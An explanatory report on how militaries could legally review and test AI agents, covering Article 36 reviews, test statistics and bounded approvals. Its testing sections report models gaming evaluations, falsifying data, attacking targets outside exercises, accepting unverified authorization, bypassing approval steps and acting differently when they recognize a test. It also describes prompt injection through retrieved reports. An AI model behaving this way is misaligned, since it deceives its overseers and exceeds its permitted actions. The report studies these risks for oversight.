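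Several lawyers have proposed more demanding reviews that agents might still pass. Buchan sees review as a "dyadic", or two-way, process in which reviewers also tell commanders how to use a weapon lawfully. Buchan's example is a robotic vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they send it out only in suitable conditions.

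This works if testers can discover which conditions matter and commanders can recognize them. A commander can see rain, but probably can't see that an agent's memory contains a misleading report from last week. The advice must also reach the people who use the weapon. The ICRC wants reviewers' conditions written into the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. McClelland, who reviewed land equipment for the British Army, thought a review could not deal with such rules because they differ from one operation to the next.

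Damian Copeland, who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, also argues in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)* that the traditional review is insufficient because it does not examine the rules on targeting in detail. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), he proposes adding a "functional review" of each task that the software performs and that targeting law regulates. For each task, reviewers would identify the relevant rules, set a standard of compliance and test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. They would then decide how much human control the task needs and who is responsible for it.

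For the targeting agent, reviewers could examine separately how it identifies armored vehicles and how it estimates the number of civilians nearby. They might find that it identifies vehicles well enough in open country but never estimates civilian numbers well enough, and require an officer to make that estimate. Separate findings are much more informative than one verdict on the whole agent. But they depend on a stable list of functions, and an open-ended agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed. Reviewers would have to set a fixed list and prevent the agent from going beyond it. In March 2024, Copeland expected Australia to try out the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months.

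Cyber weapons offer a precedent for reviewing software that changes quickly. Military programmers often build a cyber weapon for one operation and modify it repeatedly as the target's defenses change. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that standard, significant changes require a new review, but minor changes that leave the weapon's operational effects the same do not. They also recommend the German practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside the planning of an operation, so that lawyers judge a particular use against a particular target.

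The German practice could help with agents, because a lawyer who knows the targets and terrain of a specific operation has far less to predict than one who must approve an agent for any war. But a cyber weapon tailored to one network has a narrow purpose, so its makers may be able to tell whether a change alters its effects. This may be harder with an agent, whose effects can change while its purpose stays the same, as the ambulances show. Vestner and Borgesano acknowledge that the line between significant and minor changes is hard to draw in practice.

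### Repeated review in the field

If one review cannot cover an agent that keeps changing, lawyers could review it repeatedly while it is in service. Copeland proposes a "governance stage" to monitor whether a weapon remains lawful during a war, but Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognizing them. Troops may need a software update within hours, but a central Army office handles the legal reviews. McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, or letting regional commands review changes to a system that the central office has already approved. They also suggest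 a board that could prioritize urgent cases.

Local review would be faster but perhaps less independent, since a unit's lawyer advises the commander who wants the update. It could also be less expert, because a lawyer near the front would have little chance to consult the engineers who trained the model.

Because Article 36 is preventive, a state also cannot legally let a weapon acquire new behavior in combat and review that behavior only afterwards. Each review would have to cover what the weapon does now and anything it could plausibly learn to do before the next one.

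This is feasible for some systems. If a gun learns to aim further ahead of a moving target, its goal is the same, and the original review may remain valid as long as the danger to civilians doesn't grow. If the gun also learned to take shots closer to civilians because they hit more often, it would need a new review before using what it had learned. The reviewer of an open-ended agent would have to anticipate many more possible changes, so repeated review would satisfy the article only if something reliably kept the agent within limits the reviewer had already examined.

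### How well states enforce the duty

Even a strict reading of Article 36 will restrain agents only if states carry out the reviews. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The real number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it. Fourteen states took part in a British forum on weapons reviews in 2015, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). Their attendance suggests some interest but does not show that they review weapons systematically.

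No international body checks the reviews. States that have joined the protocol can ask one another about their procedures, but none has to publish its findings. Many keep them secret for security reasons, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a state rejected a weapon, approved it with strict conditions or never reviewed it.

Reviewers also have more power in some governments than in others. McClelland notes that some can effectively veto a weapon, while others only give advice. The ICRC thinks a government would find it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favorable finding, but one that ignored its lawyers in secret would face little outside pressure.

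Some major military powers remain outside the protocol. The United States and Israel review weapons anyway, and Buchan knows of no other non-member that does. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states that never joined. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, whose members promise to respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower and would require a review before a state fields a weapon, but not while the state is still studying or developing it.

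### What the United States does

American policy is in some ways stricter than the practice of many states that have joined the protocol. According to McKee and Colclough, a Pentagon directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. If the weapon violates no specific ban and meets the rules on suffering and indiscriminate effects, the lawyers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement. The ICRC reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and that the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

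The policy is also narrower than Article 36, because the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare more generally. The Pentagon can rewrite the policy by itself, as it can Directive 3000.09.

The policy does not make clear when a changed agent needs a new legal review. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects, the Army's earlier legal opinion no longer holds. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review. If the Army decided that replacing a model was not a substantial modification as long as the mission stayed the same, the targeting agent could keep proposing strikes under the legal opinion written for its old model.

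## Why an agent's test results may not predict its behaviour in service

When DOT&E reads a test plan, or an army's lawyers review a weapon, they need to know how the system will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Testers can't try every situation even with simple software, so they choose a few cases to stand for the rest. If those cases represent an agent's behaviour well, officials can approve agents in roughly the way they approve missiles. If they don't, the military has to delay the agents or find another basis for approving them.

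### How testers get by with few tests

Suppose a program tells convoys whether a vehicle may cross a bridge that can carry 60 tons. Testers divide the possible weights into those the bridge can carry and those it can't, and try one or two from each group. They also try 59, 60 and 61 tons, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundary, such as writing "less than 60" when they mean "60 or less".

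Testers need a different shortcut for combinations of conditions. If the program has ten on-off settings, such as ice, darkness and flooding, there are 1,024 combinations. In ordinary software, most faults appear when one or two settings take particular values, so testers look for a small set of tests that includes every pair of values for any two settings. Six tests are enough for ten on-off settings.

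These shortcuts depend on what testers know about the program. Trying one weight per class works if the program treats every weight in the class alike, and boundary tests work if testers know where the boundaries are. Testing pairs works if testers can list the settings that matter and if faults rarely depend on many settings at once. Testers must also be able to tell whether a single answer is right, which is easy for a bridge and a weight.

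### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues looked for assumptions of this kind in published military practice. They screened 26 documents, mostly directives, frameworks and advisory reports, and extracted the 240 testing practices on which they based their case. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They then compared what the practices take for granted with seven properties of agents:

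- Persistent memory: the agent keeps information from earlier sessions and earlier operators.
- Flexible objectives: it changes its priorities as circumstances change, without new instructions.
- Expanding connections: it may gain access to more databases, tools and other agents after approval.
- Open-ended actions: it works out new actions from its goal, and designers can't list them all in advance.
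- Information seeking: it chooses which sources to query.
- Accumulating variation: small differences between runs grow, because each step depends on the one before.
- Delegation: it hands parts of a task to other agents, often in ordinary language.

They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. Three are about whether testers can specify the system in advance, three about whether it stays stable, one about whether the behaviour of its parts predicts the behaviour of the whole, and one about whether a person can supervise it.

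**Specifying the system.** Testers assume that they can divide a system's behavior into classes, as they did with the weights, but this goes wrong with the headquarters agent's two reassignments. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put moving the maintenance unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack in the same class, "move one unit to another task", and might test only one of them. If the agent handled the maintenance unit sensibly, the test would count as evidence about the screening unit too, although a mistake with the screening unit could lose the battle. The tester could add a class for units screening an attack, but would then need others for units that hold a bridge, guard a flank or wait in reserve. How dangerous a move is depends on the plan, the hour and the enemy, so the classes would multiply with every new operation.

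Testers who look only at the final proposal will also miss some failures. An agent might propose a sensible reassignment after opening a database it had no permission to use, or after inventing a readiness figure that happened to be right. Testers therefore have to judge the whole sequence of steps the agent took, and many different sequences may be acceptable.

An agent can also choose some of its own inputs, though testers assume that they control them. Suppose testers cut one radio network to measure the effect on the agent's plans, and the agent then consults different databases. If the plans get worse, the testers can't easily tell whether the lost network or the change of databases caused it. The text that the agent retrieves may also contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its operator, so checking that a report has the right format does not show that it is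 safe for the agent to read.

The remaining assumption in this group is that testers know every system the agent connects to. In one scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, an ally's system joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The test certificate then no longer matches the network.

Repeated trials are useful if each one draws on the same underlying process, which is doubtful for an agent whose runs vary and whose memory grows. Testers also assume that their results remain valid until somebody announces a change. But an agent that keeps a picture of enemy ships across several watches passes its own guesses to the next officer along with the actual sightings, and those guesses affect what it does later. Its software version hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would solve this, but the agent needs to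 remember earlier watches to do its job.

The standard for judging the agent is also supposed to stay fixed. An agent may give the same order to move fuel from one brigade to another because it has responded correctly to new intelligence or because it has misunderstood what the commander wants.

Engineers usually test components before the assembled system, assuming that how a component behaves alone is a good guide to how it will behave with the others. A planning agent might delegate supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents, each of which returns a sound plan. If the three plans assume different positions and timetables, the fault arises only when they are combined. Testing the whole system can catch this, but the results may be too noisy to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects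 were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Many test plans rely on a human operator who understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it. Decades of research on automation suggest that this safeguard weakens as automation improves. More automation tends to improve routine performance, but people then notice failures later and recover from them less well.

Some of these problems also arise in networks of ordinary weapons, whose connections change and whose parts interfere with one another. An army could make several of the assumptions hold again by restricting the agent, for instance by clearing its memory or fixing its list of tools. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims about an agent with such limits. The difficulty of sorting proposals by danger seems harder to remove, because it comes from the work itself and would be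 just as great if a human planner proposed the reassignments.

The argument also has gaps. Public documents describe formal procedures better than the unwritten skill of experienced testers, who may already handle some of these problems. The researchers drew their interviewees from personal contacts, and most of the literature they reviewed is older than military agents. They ran no experiments, so they can show that a familiar inference lacks support, but not how often it would be wrong.

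### How many trials a rare failure needs

Testers who can't divide behaviour into classes could instead run the agent many times in realistic situations and count its failures. This requires less understanding of the system but many more trials.

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate they cannot rule out is about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 proposals therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If the agent fails once during testing, testers need about 4,700 trials to show that it fails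 less than once in 1,000.

Such low rates matter because armies would use agents heavily. If 40 headquarters each received 50 proposals a day, an agent that made a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 would make two a day. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would make one about every 50 days.

AI developers already run tests on this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied one of its strongest models, includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions described the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, so its rate under those instructions was probably below 1 in 6,700.

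The two results also show that a model's failure rate depends on its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger effect when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more explicitly. Staff officers word their requests differently every day, so testers would have to try a range of wordings as well as a range of military situations.

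Astra's trials were feasible because software ran them. Officers can't grade 300,000 military plans, and automated graders make errors too. Richard and colleagues report that no AI judge did well on every kind of task in the first expert-annotated test of AI judges for agents' trajectories. They also report that rewording the grading instructions could change a verdict even when the meaning stayed the same. If a judge missed half of the dangerous proposals, 3,000 trials in which it flagged none would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 500.

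All these figures assume that trials are independent, but proposals from the same exercise are correlated. Suppose testers collect 3,000 clean proposals from 30 exercises, 100 from each. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each exercise and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 proposals carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. The testers could then rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 90, rather than the 1 in 1,000 they had hoped for. Adding exercises would help much more than lengthening them, but exercises are the most expensive part of testing for an army.

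### Errors over a long task

An agent's chance of failing a task also depends on how many steps the task takes. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes a 200-step task about 82 percent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). If each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, that falls to about 37 percent.

Testers would struggle to tell these two agents apart by checking individual steps. The better agent would have an 82 percent chance of getting through 200 separate checks without a mistake, but the worse one would still have a 37 percent chance. To complete 99 percent of its 200-step tasks, an agent could make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

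This calculation is often too pessimistic, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the weaker agent repaired nine out of ten, its rate of lasting errors would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percent per step, and it would complete about 90 percent of its tasks. More tasks are also free of mistakes when the mistakes come in groups. The weaker agent makes one mistake per task on average, but if its mistakes came in runs of ten, perhaps because it had misread one database, about 90 percent of its tasks would contain none and the rest would go badly wrong.

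Errors can also make the figures worse when later steps build on them. An agent that misjudges a unit's position at step 5 may plan the unit's fuel, route and air cover around the wrong position, and every later step will look consistent with the earlier ones.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly the agent learns of its mistakes. A program that crashes gives an immediate and fairly specific error message, which helps explain why agents can finish long programming tasks. A headquarters may learn of a bad reassignment only when the attack fails, and by then the agent can't undo it. Success at long programming tasks is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can finish long planning tasks than the number of steps suggests.

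### When the supplier changes the model

Testers learn only about the particular model they test. If a missile gets a new fuse, engineers can usually work out which test results still hold, because they know what the fuse does and which parts it interacts with. But retraining changes a model throughout, and nobody can tell from a list of the changes how its behaviour will be affected.

Real models change unevenly too, much like the hypothetical targeting agent that improved on average but made more errors in daylight. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, found that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it accepted claims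 of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An army might consider that a bad trade, since an enemy could pretend to be a higher headquarters. When OpenAI monitored GPT-6 Astra in simulated work, the model drew fewer warnings overall than its predecessor, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Anthropic released four new models between June and the beginning of September 2026, and the Pentagon has set itself a 30-day target for fielding new models. If an army replaced its agent's model every month and started its evidence afresh each time, it would need the following numbers of clean, independent trials:

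| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for each model | Trials a day, testing all month | Trials a day, finishing in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 430 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 43,000 |

If a new model arrived every month, an army that spent the whole month testing each one would have no time to use it before its successor arrived. Finishing the tests in a week would leave about three weeks of use. Software could run 430 simulated trials a day, but no army could hold that many independent field exercises.

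Testing each new model from scratch may be too strict. Testers could reuse their scenarios and look first for the old model's known faults. Some of the earlier evidence would surely remain relevant, but, as with the targeting agent, nobody can say how much without testing the new model. An army could also pay its supplier to leave a model unchanged for a year, though it would then be using an older model. It would have to make sure that the model had not changed, since OpenAI warns that later versions of a launched model may score differently from the version it tested at launch.

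### Models that recognize tests

Even many independent trials of an unchanged model predict its behaviour in service only if it acts the same way there as in testing. Recent language models can often distinguish a test from real use, which is usually called *evaluation awareness*, though it need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that affect a model's behaviour.

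Researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, asking it afterwards whether the situation seemed real, or examining the activity inside its network. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments. Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. An older model, GPT-5.5, did so in 27.7 percent of runs at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, good or bad. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

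Making tests more realistic reduces how often agents recognize them, but doesn't eliminate the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to AI systems and had Astra redo the last part of each, using software that imitated the original tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work, which several different models had done. When another model was asked to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the imitation 42.6 percent of the time, somewhat less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

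Models probably recognize tests more often than their written output shows. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into words to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic found them in about 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding test and 16 percent of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. In another Anthropic case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked with a lonely user for many simulated months. Its internal activity suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading.

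A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, and the evidence on this is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which its researchers weakened three of Claude Mythos 5's internal signals associated with recognizing tests, one at a time. They ran the model through 200 simulated scenarios, favoring ones in which it often mentioned being in a test. Weakening one of the signals made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, including by accepting authorization it couldn't verify and getting around steps that required approval. For comparison, the researchers also weakened five signals unrelated to tests, which changed the amount of misbehavior by comparable or smaller amounts, so the experiment is only modest evidence that recognizing tests was restraining the model's misbehavior.

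Similarly, in earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo, summarized by Vishwarupe and colleagues, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and fewer when they added it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of openly available reasoning models in which saying they recognized a test had little effect on their behavior, though another study found that it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behavior in Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests extremely rarely said they recognized a test, but noted that this sets only a lower limit on how often they did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also notes that a model may recognize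 a test without ever mentioning it.

Running more trials would not show whether an agent will behave in service as it did in tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test and badly whenever it is in service, and the other behaves well half the time in both. A score that weights the two settings equally is 50 percent for each model, so it can't distinguish them. Evaluators have to measure behaviour separately in conditions that look like a test and in conditions that look like service. In another of their hypothetical examples, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, below a limit of 10 percent. If recognizing the test lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, it will scheme 25 percent of the time in service.

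Some test results are informative even if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If it attacks a forbidden target, for example, testers know that it can. Test recognition mainly weakens reassuring results, which are the ones a program needs for approval.

A military could compare an agent's test results with records of its daily use in ordinary office work, but it has no such records for a major war. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem because it has no records of real use with stakes as high as those in its most dramatic tests. It therefore can't tell whether its models would also suspect a test in a real emergency. If they would, their behavior in the tests might be a fair guide to how they would act in the emergency.

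A model that mistakes a real emergency for a test is also dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do. Armies hold exercises far more often than they fight wars, and the exercises often use the same software and forms as real operations, so an agent might have good statistical grounds for treating the first reports of an invasion as another exercise.

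### The comparison with human staff

These standards would rule out every human staff officer, so supporters of agents can reasonably ask why software should have to meet them. A new operations officer doesn't have to complete 3,000 independent trials before she may propose moving a unit. Her behavior doesn't divide neatly into classes, she remembers things, and she may misunderstand what the commander wants. Two human staffs with the same information will usually produce different plans, and nobody considers either staff defective for it. People also behave better during inspections. Armies trust their officers anyway because they have trained them for years, promoted them gradually and had more senior officers supervise them.

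The objection is right that exhaustive testing can't be required. Agents even have some advantages as test subjects. Testers can put a copy of an agent through the same crisis a thousand times with small variations and clear its memory between runs, which they can't do with an officer.

The comparison between officers and agents is weaker where armies rely on what they know about people in general. An officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map and count trucks, so her commander can infer a good deal about her other abilities from a few exercises. That inference is less safe with an agent, which may produce an excellent plan and then miscount the trucks. The commander also knows roughly how people fail when they are tired, frightened or ambitious, and armies have built their procedures around those failures, but they have much less experience of how agents fail.

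Human mistakes are also more varied than an agent's. The staffs of forty headquarters differ in experience and temperament, so a deception that fools one may not fool another. If all forty use the same model, they may share a weakness, and an enemy who finds it can exploit it at every headquarters on the same day.

Rank works partly because officers care about their careers and the lives of their soldiers, and an army can dismiss or court-martial those who are reckless. An army can switch an agent off, but it can't count on that threat to make the agent careful. The people who chose the agent can still be held responsible, though they may not have been able to foresee what it did.

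Supervision also becomes harder at an agent's speed. A colonel can question a major about the one plan the major has worked on all afternoon. If an agent sends a proposal every two minutes, it produces 360 in a twelve-hour shift, and an officer who spends five minutes on each can check at most 144. Richard and colleagues warn that approval can become routine in such conditions, and they recommend recording how often operators reject a proposal and why. But a falling rejection rate could mean either that the agent had improved or that the officers had stopped reading the proposals.

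An army could still let an agent earn trust somewhat as an officer does. It might start the agent on fuel schedules under close supervision, then let it propose reassignments once it had a good record. But unlike an officer's record, which carries over to a new post, an agent's record belongs to a particular model. An army that replaced the model every month would repeatedly be giving duties meant for an experienced agent to a model with no record.

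## The view that the rules will adapt and admit bounded agents

If an army keeps replacing the model behind its agent, the agent may never build up the kind of record that earns an officer more responsibility. Some reformers think the army could still approve the agent for a narrow task. Testers can't show that an agent will behave well in every situation, but they might show that it can safely propose routes for fuel trucks in one region, using four databases, for the next two months. If the army can stop the agent from doing anything else, testers need much less evidence about what else it might do.

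Richard and colleagues give this view qualified support. They found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind military tests. They conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably, but could support several narrower claims once they mature. Many of the methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command-and-control conditions.

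### The parts of a bounded approval

Reformers would start with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Suppose an army claims that its agent won't send fuel trucks over bridges too weak to carry them, because it never proposed doing so in 1,000 simulated convoys. The army then has to explain why the simulations are a good guide to real convoys, perhaps because the agent reads bridge limits from the same database in both and engineers keep that database up to date. If the engineers stop updating it during a war, the claim loses its support, even though the test results are still accurate. Richard and colleagues think this link between evidence and claim is the weak part of most assurance cases for agents. Writing the argument down doesn't make it sound, but it lets reviewers challenge specific assumptions.

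The claims apply only within an operating envelope, the stated set of tasks, places, inputs and conditions for which the army approves the agent. Makers of self-driving cars already declare the weather, road types and speeds in which a car may drive itself, then sample test scenarios from that range. Testers can measure how much of the declared range they have covered, but this doesn't tell them whether the range includes everything that matters. For example, a carmaker that forgot to include low sun could cover its whole declared range without testing how the car drives into a sunset.

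Testers then judge the agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it took, as well as its final proposal. Some of this is easy to automate. For example, a program can check that the agent looked up a bridge's current limit before routing trucks over it, and that it never opened the personnel files. Such checks still work when the agent's wording varies or the model changes, but they don't show whether the agent drew sensible conclusions from what it read. Officers can judge that slowly, and AI judges can do it quickly but are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They would use AI judges to explore and sort results but would not rely on them for certification.

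A runtime constraint is a limit that separate software or hardware enforces while the system operates, whatever the AI model outputs. When the agent tries to use a tool, its request goes first to a checker, an ordinary program that blocks anything its written rules forbid. Testers know how to test ordinary programs, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a set of rules never permits a particular action, so the evidence about the checker is likely to be the strongest in the case. However, the checker can enforce only rules that somebody can write precisely. "Send no messages outside the headquarters" is easy to write as a rule, but "don't expose the main attack" is hard because applying it requires understanding the plan.

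An agent could also do harm through a series of permitted actions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" to limit this. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must stop for new authorization when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. With a limit of 5, an agent could take ten actions scored at 0.5 before it had to stop. However, someone has to choose the scores, and two actions that are each easy to undo may be hard to undo together.

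To measure variation between runs, testers give the agent the same situation many times while holding its model, tools, settings and starting memory fixed. The results show a commander how much of a proposal is due to chance and give testers a baseline for spotting later changes. Averages can hide serious problems, because an agent that gives a sound proposal in every run of 49 situations and a disastrous one in every run of the fiftieth still averages 98 percent. The army would therefore need a limit for each situation. Even then, the baseline describes the agent with its starting memory and may not describe it a month later.

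In staged fielding, the army first uses the agent where mistakes would do little harm. Officers might at first make their own decisions and look at the agent's proposals only afterwards. Later they could see the proposals before deciding, and later still the agent could cover more units. The army would get evidence from real data and real users, even about a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. But the early stages deliberately exclude the most dangerous decisions, so a good record with fuel trucks is weak evidence of how the agent would handle tanks.

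Once the agent is in service, monitoring software can compare its behavior with the baseline and raise an alarm if, for example, it starts querying a database it had rarely used. Slow changes are harder to catch because a monitor that keeps updating its definition of normal behavior can come to include them. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as the army approved it and occasionally giving both versions the same live inputs. If their proposals start to differ by more than the usual variation, the memory the agent has accumulated in service is a likely cause. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, since an agent should change its proposals when the war changes. Nobody has yet worked out how large a change should trigger a new test.

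Finally, the approval expires, so a named official has to decide at regular intervals whether the old evidence still applies, even if nobody has declared a change to the system. Expiry doesn't itself produce new evidence, however, and a busy official could simply sign the renewal. Richard and colleagues also mention that American medical regulators can give a manufacturer advance approval for a limited range of modifications. An army could use this approach to add a database without repeating every test, but it would be less useful for a new model, whose behavior is harder to predict.

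### An approval for the headquarters agent

The headquarters agent described so far can propose reassigning any unit, and testers have no good way to sort those proposals by danger. To get it approved, the army would have to give it a narrower job. An approval might have the following terms (all numbers are illustrative).

| Part of the approval | Terms |
|---|---|
| Role | Propose moves for supply, transport and maintenance units in one corps's rear area |
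| Permitted tools | Read-only access to unit status, stocks, road conditions and current orders; a route calculator; a form for submitting proposals |
| Forbidden actions | Sending orders or messages to units; changing records; proposing moves for any other kind of unit; adding tools; delegating to other agents |
| Human sign-off | A logistics officer approves every move; the operations officer must also approve any move within 24 hours of a planned attack |
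| Speed limit | 20 proposals in each 12-hour shift |
| Memory | Erased at the end of each shift, except for a list of approved moves |
| Expiry | After 60 days, or at the end of the operation if that comes sooner |

Testers begin with the checker that blocks forbidden actions. A red team, which plays the enemy, tries to get forbidden requests past it, for instance by hiding instructions in a supply report. If any attempt succeeds, engineers repair the checker and the red team starts again.

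Next they test the agent's judgment. The army decides in advance that it will accept a serious mistake, such as leaving a brigade without fuel, in at most 1 proposal in 100. Testers write 600 separate situations, and two officers grade each proposal. The agent passes if it makes no more than one serious mistake. An agent whose true rate of serious mistakes was 1 in 100 would have about a 2 percent chance of passing, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about an 88 percent chance. If each grading takes 15 minutes, the job takes eight officers about a week. An army could repeat a test of that size, but not the hundreds of thousands of trials it would need to rule out very rare failures.

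Testers also run 50 of the situations 20 times each and require an acceptable proposal in at least 19 of the 20 runs for each situation. In a field exercise, they mix bad proposals in with the agent's own and count how many the logistics officers catch.

The commander can now estimate the risk. At 40 proposals a day, the agent makes 2,400 in 60 days. If it makes serious mistakes at the highest rate the army accepts, 24 of those will be seriously wrong. If officers catch nine out of ten, two or three bad moves will go ahead. The commander may find this acceptable in exchange for faster planning, especially if the human logistics staff makes as many mistakes.

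The approval also lists events that require new tests before the 60 days are up:

- The supplier replaces the model, in which case testers repeat everything.
- The army adds a database, a tool or another kind of unit.
- A forbidden request gets past the checker.
- Officers start rejecting proposals much more or less often than they did in the tests.
- The army learns that an enemy has tampered with the supply data.

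Adding a second agent would reopen the whole approval, even if that agent had passed its own tests. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers got unsafe output 43 percent of the time from a combination of two models, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

Some risks would remain. The same few people probably wrote the 600 situations, so the set may omit situations they all overlooked. Supply units can also affect operations in ways the approval doesn't cover. If the agent sensibly moves fuel forward two days before an attack, an enemy watching the trucks may work out where the attack will come.

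### What the X-62A flights showed

The US Air Force has already used fixed limits to test AI whose behavior it could not fully predict. In December 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began letting machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight control software. The agents had learned to maneuver a fighter and were far narrower than a language model, but as with language models, engineers could not fully explain their decisions.

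The school left the aircraft's existing safety system, proven in the late 1990s, unchanged for the AI flights. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight had been rated low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The pilots could also switch the AI off, and the dogfights had further stopping rules. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

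Because the limits did not depend on the agents, engineers could change the agents quickly. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that they sometimes swapped one set of algorithms for another in minutes, and could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. This speed was useful partly because the first flights differed somewhat from the simulations, as DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

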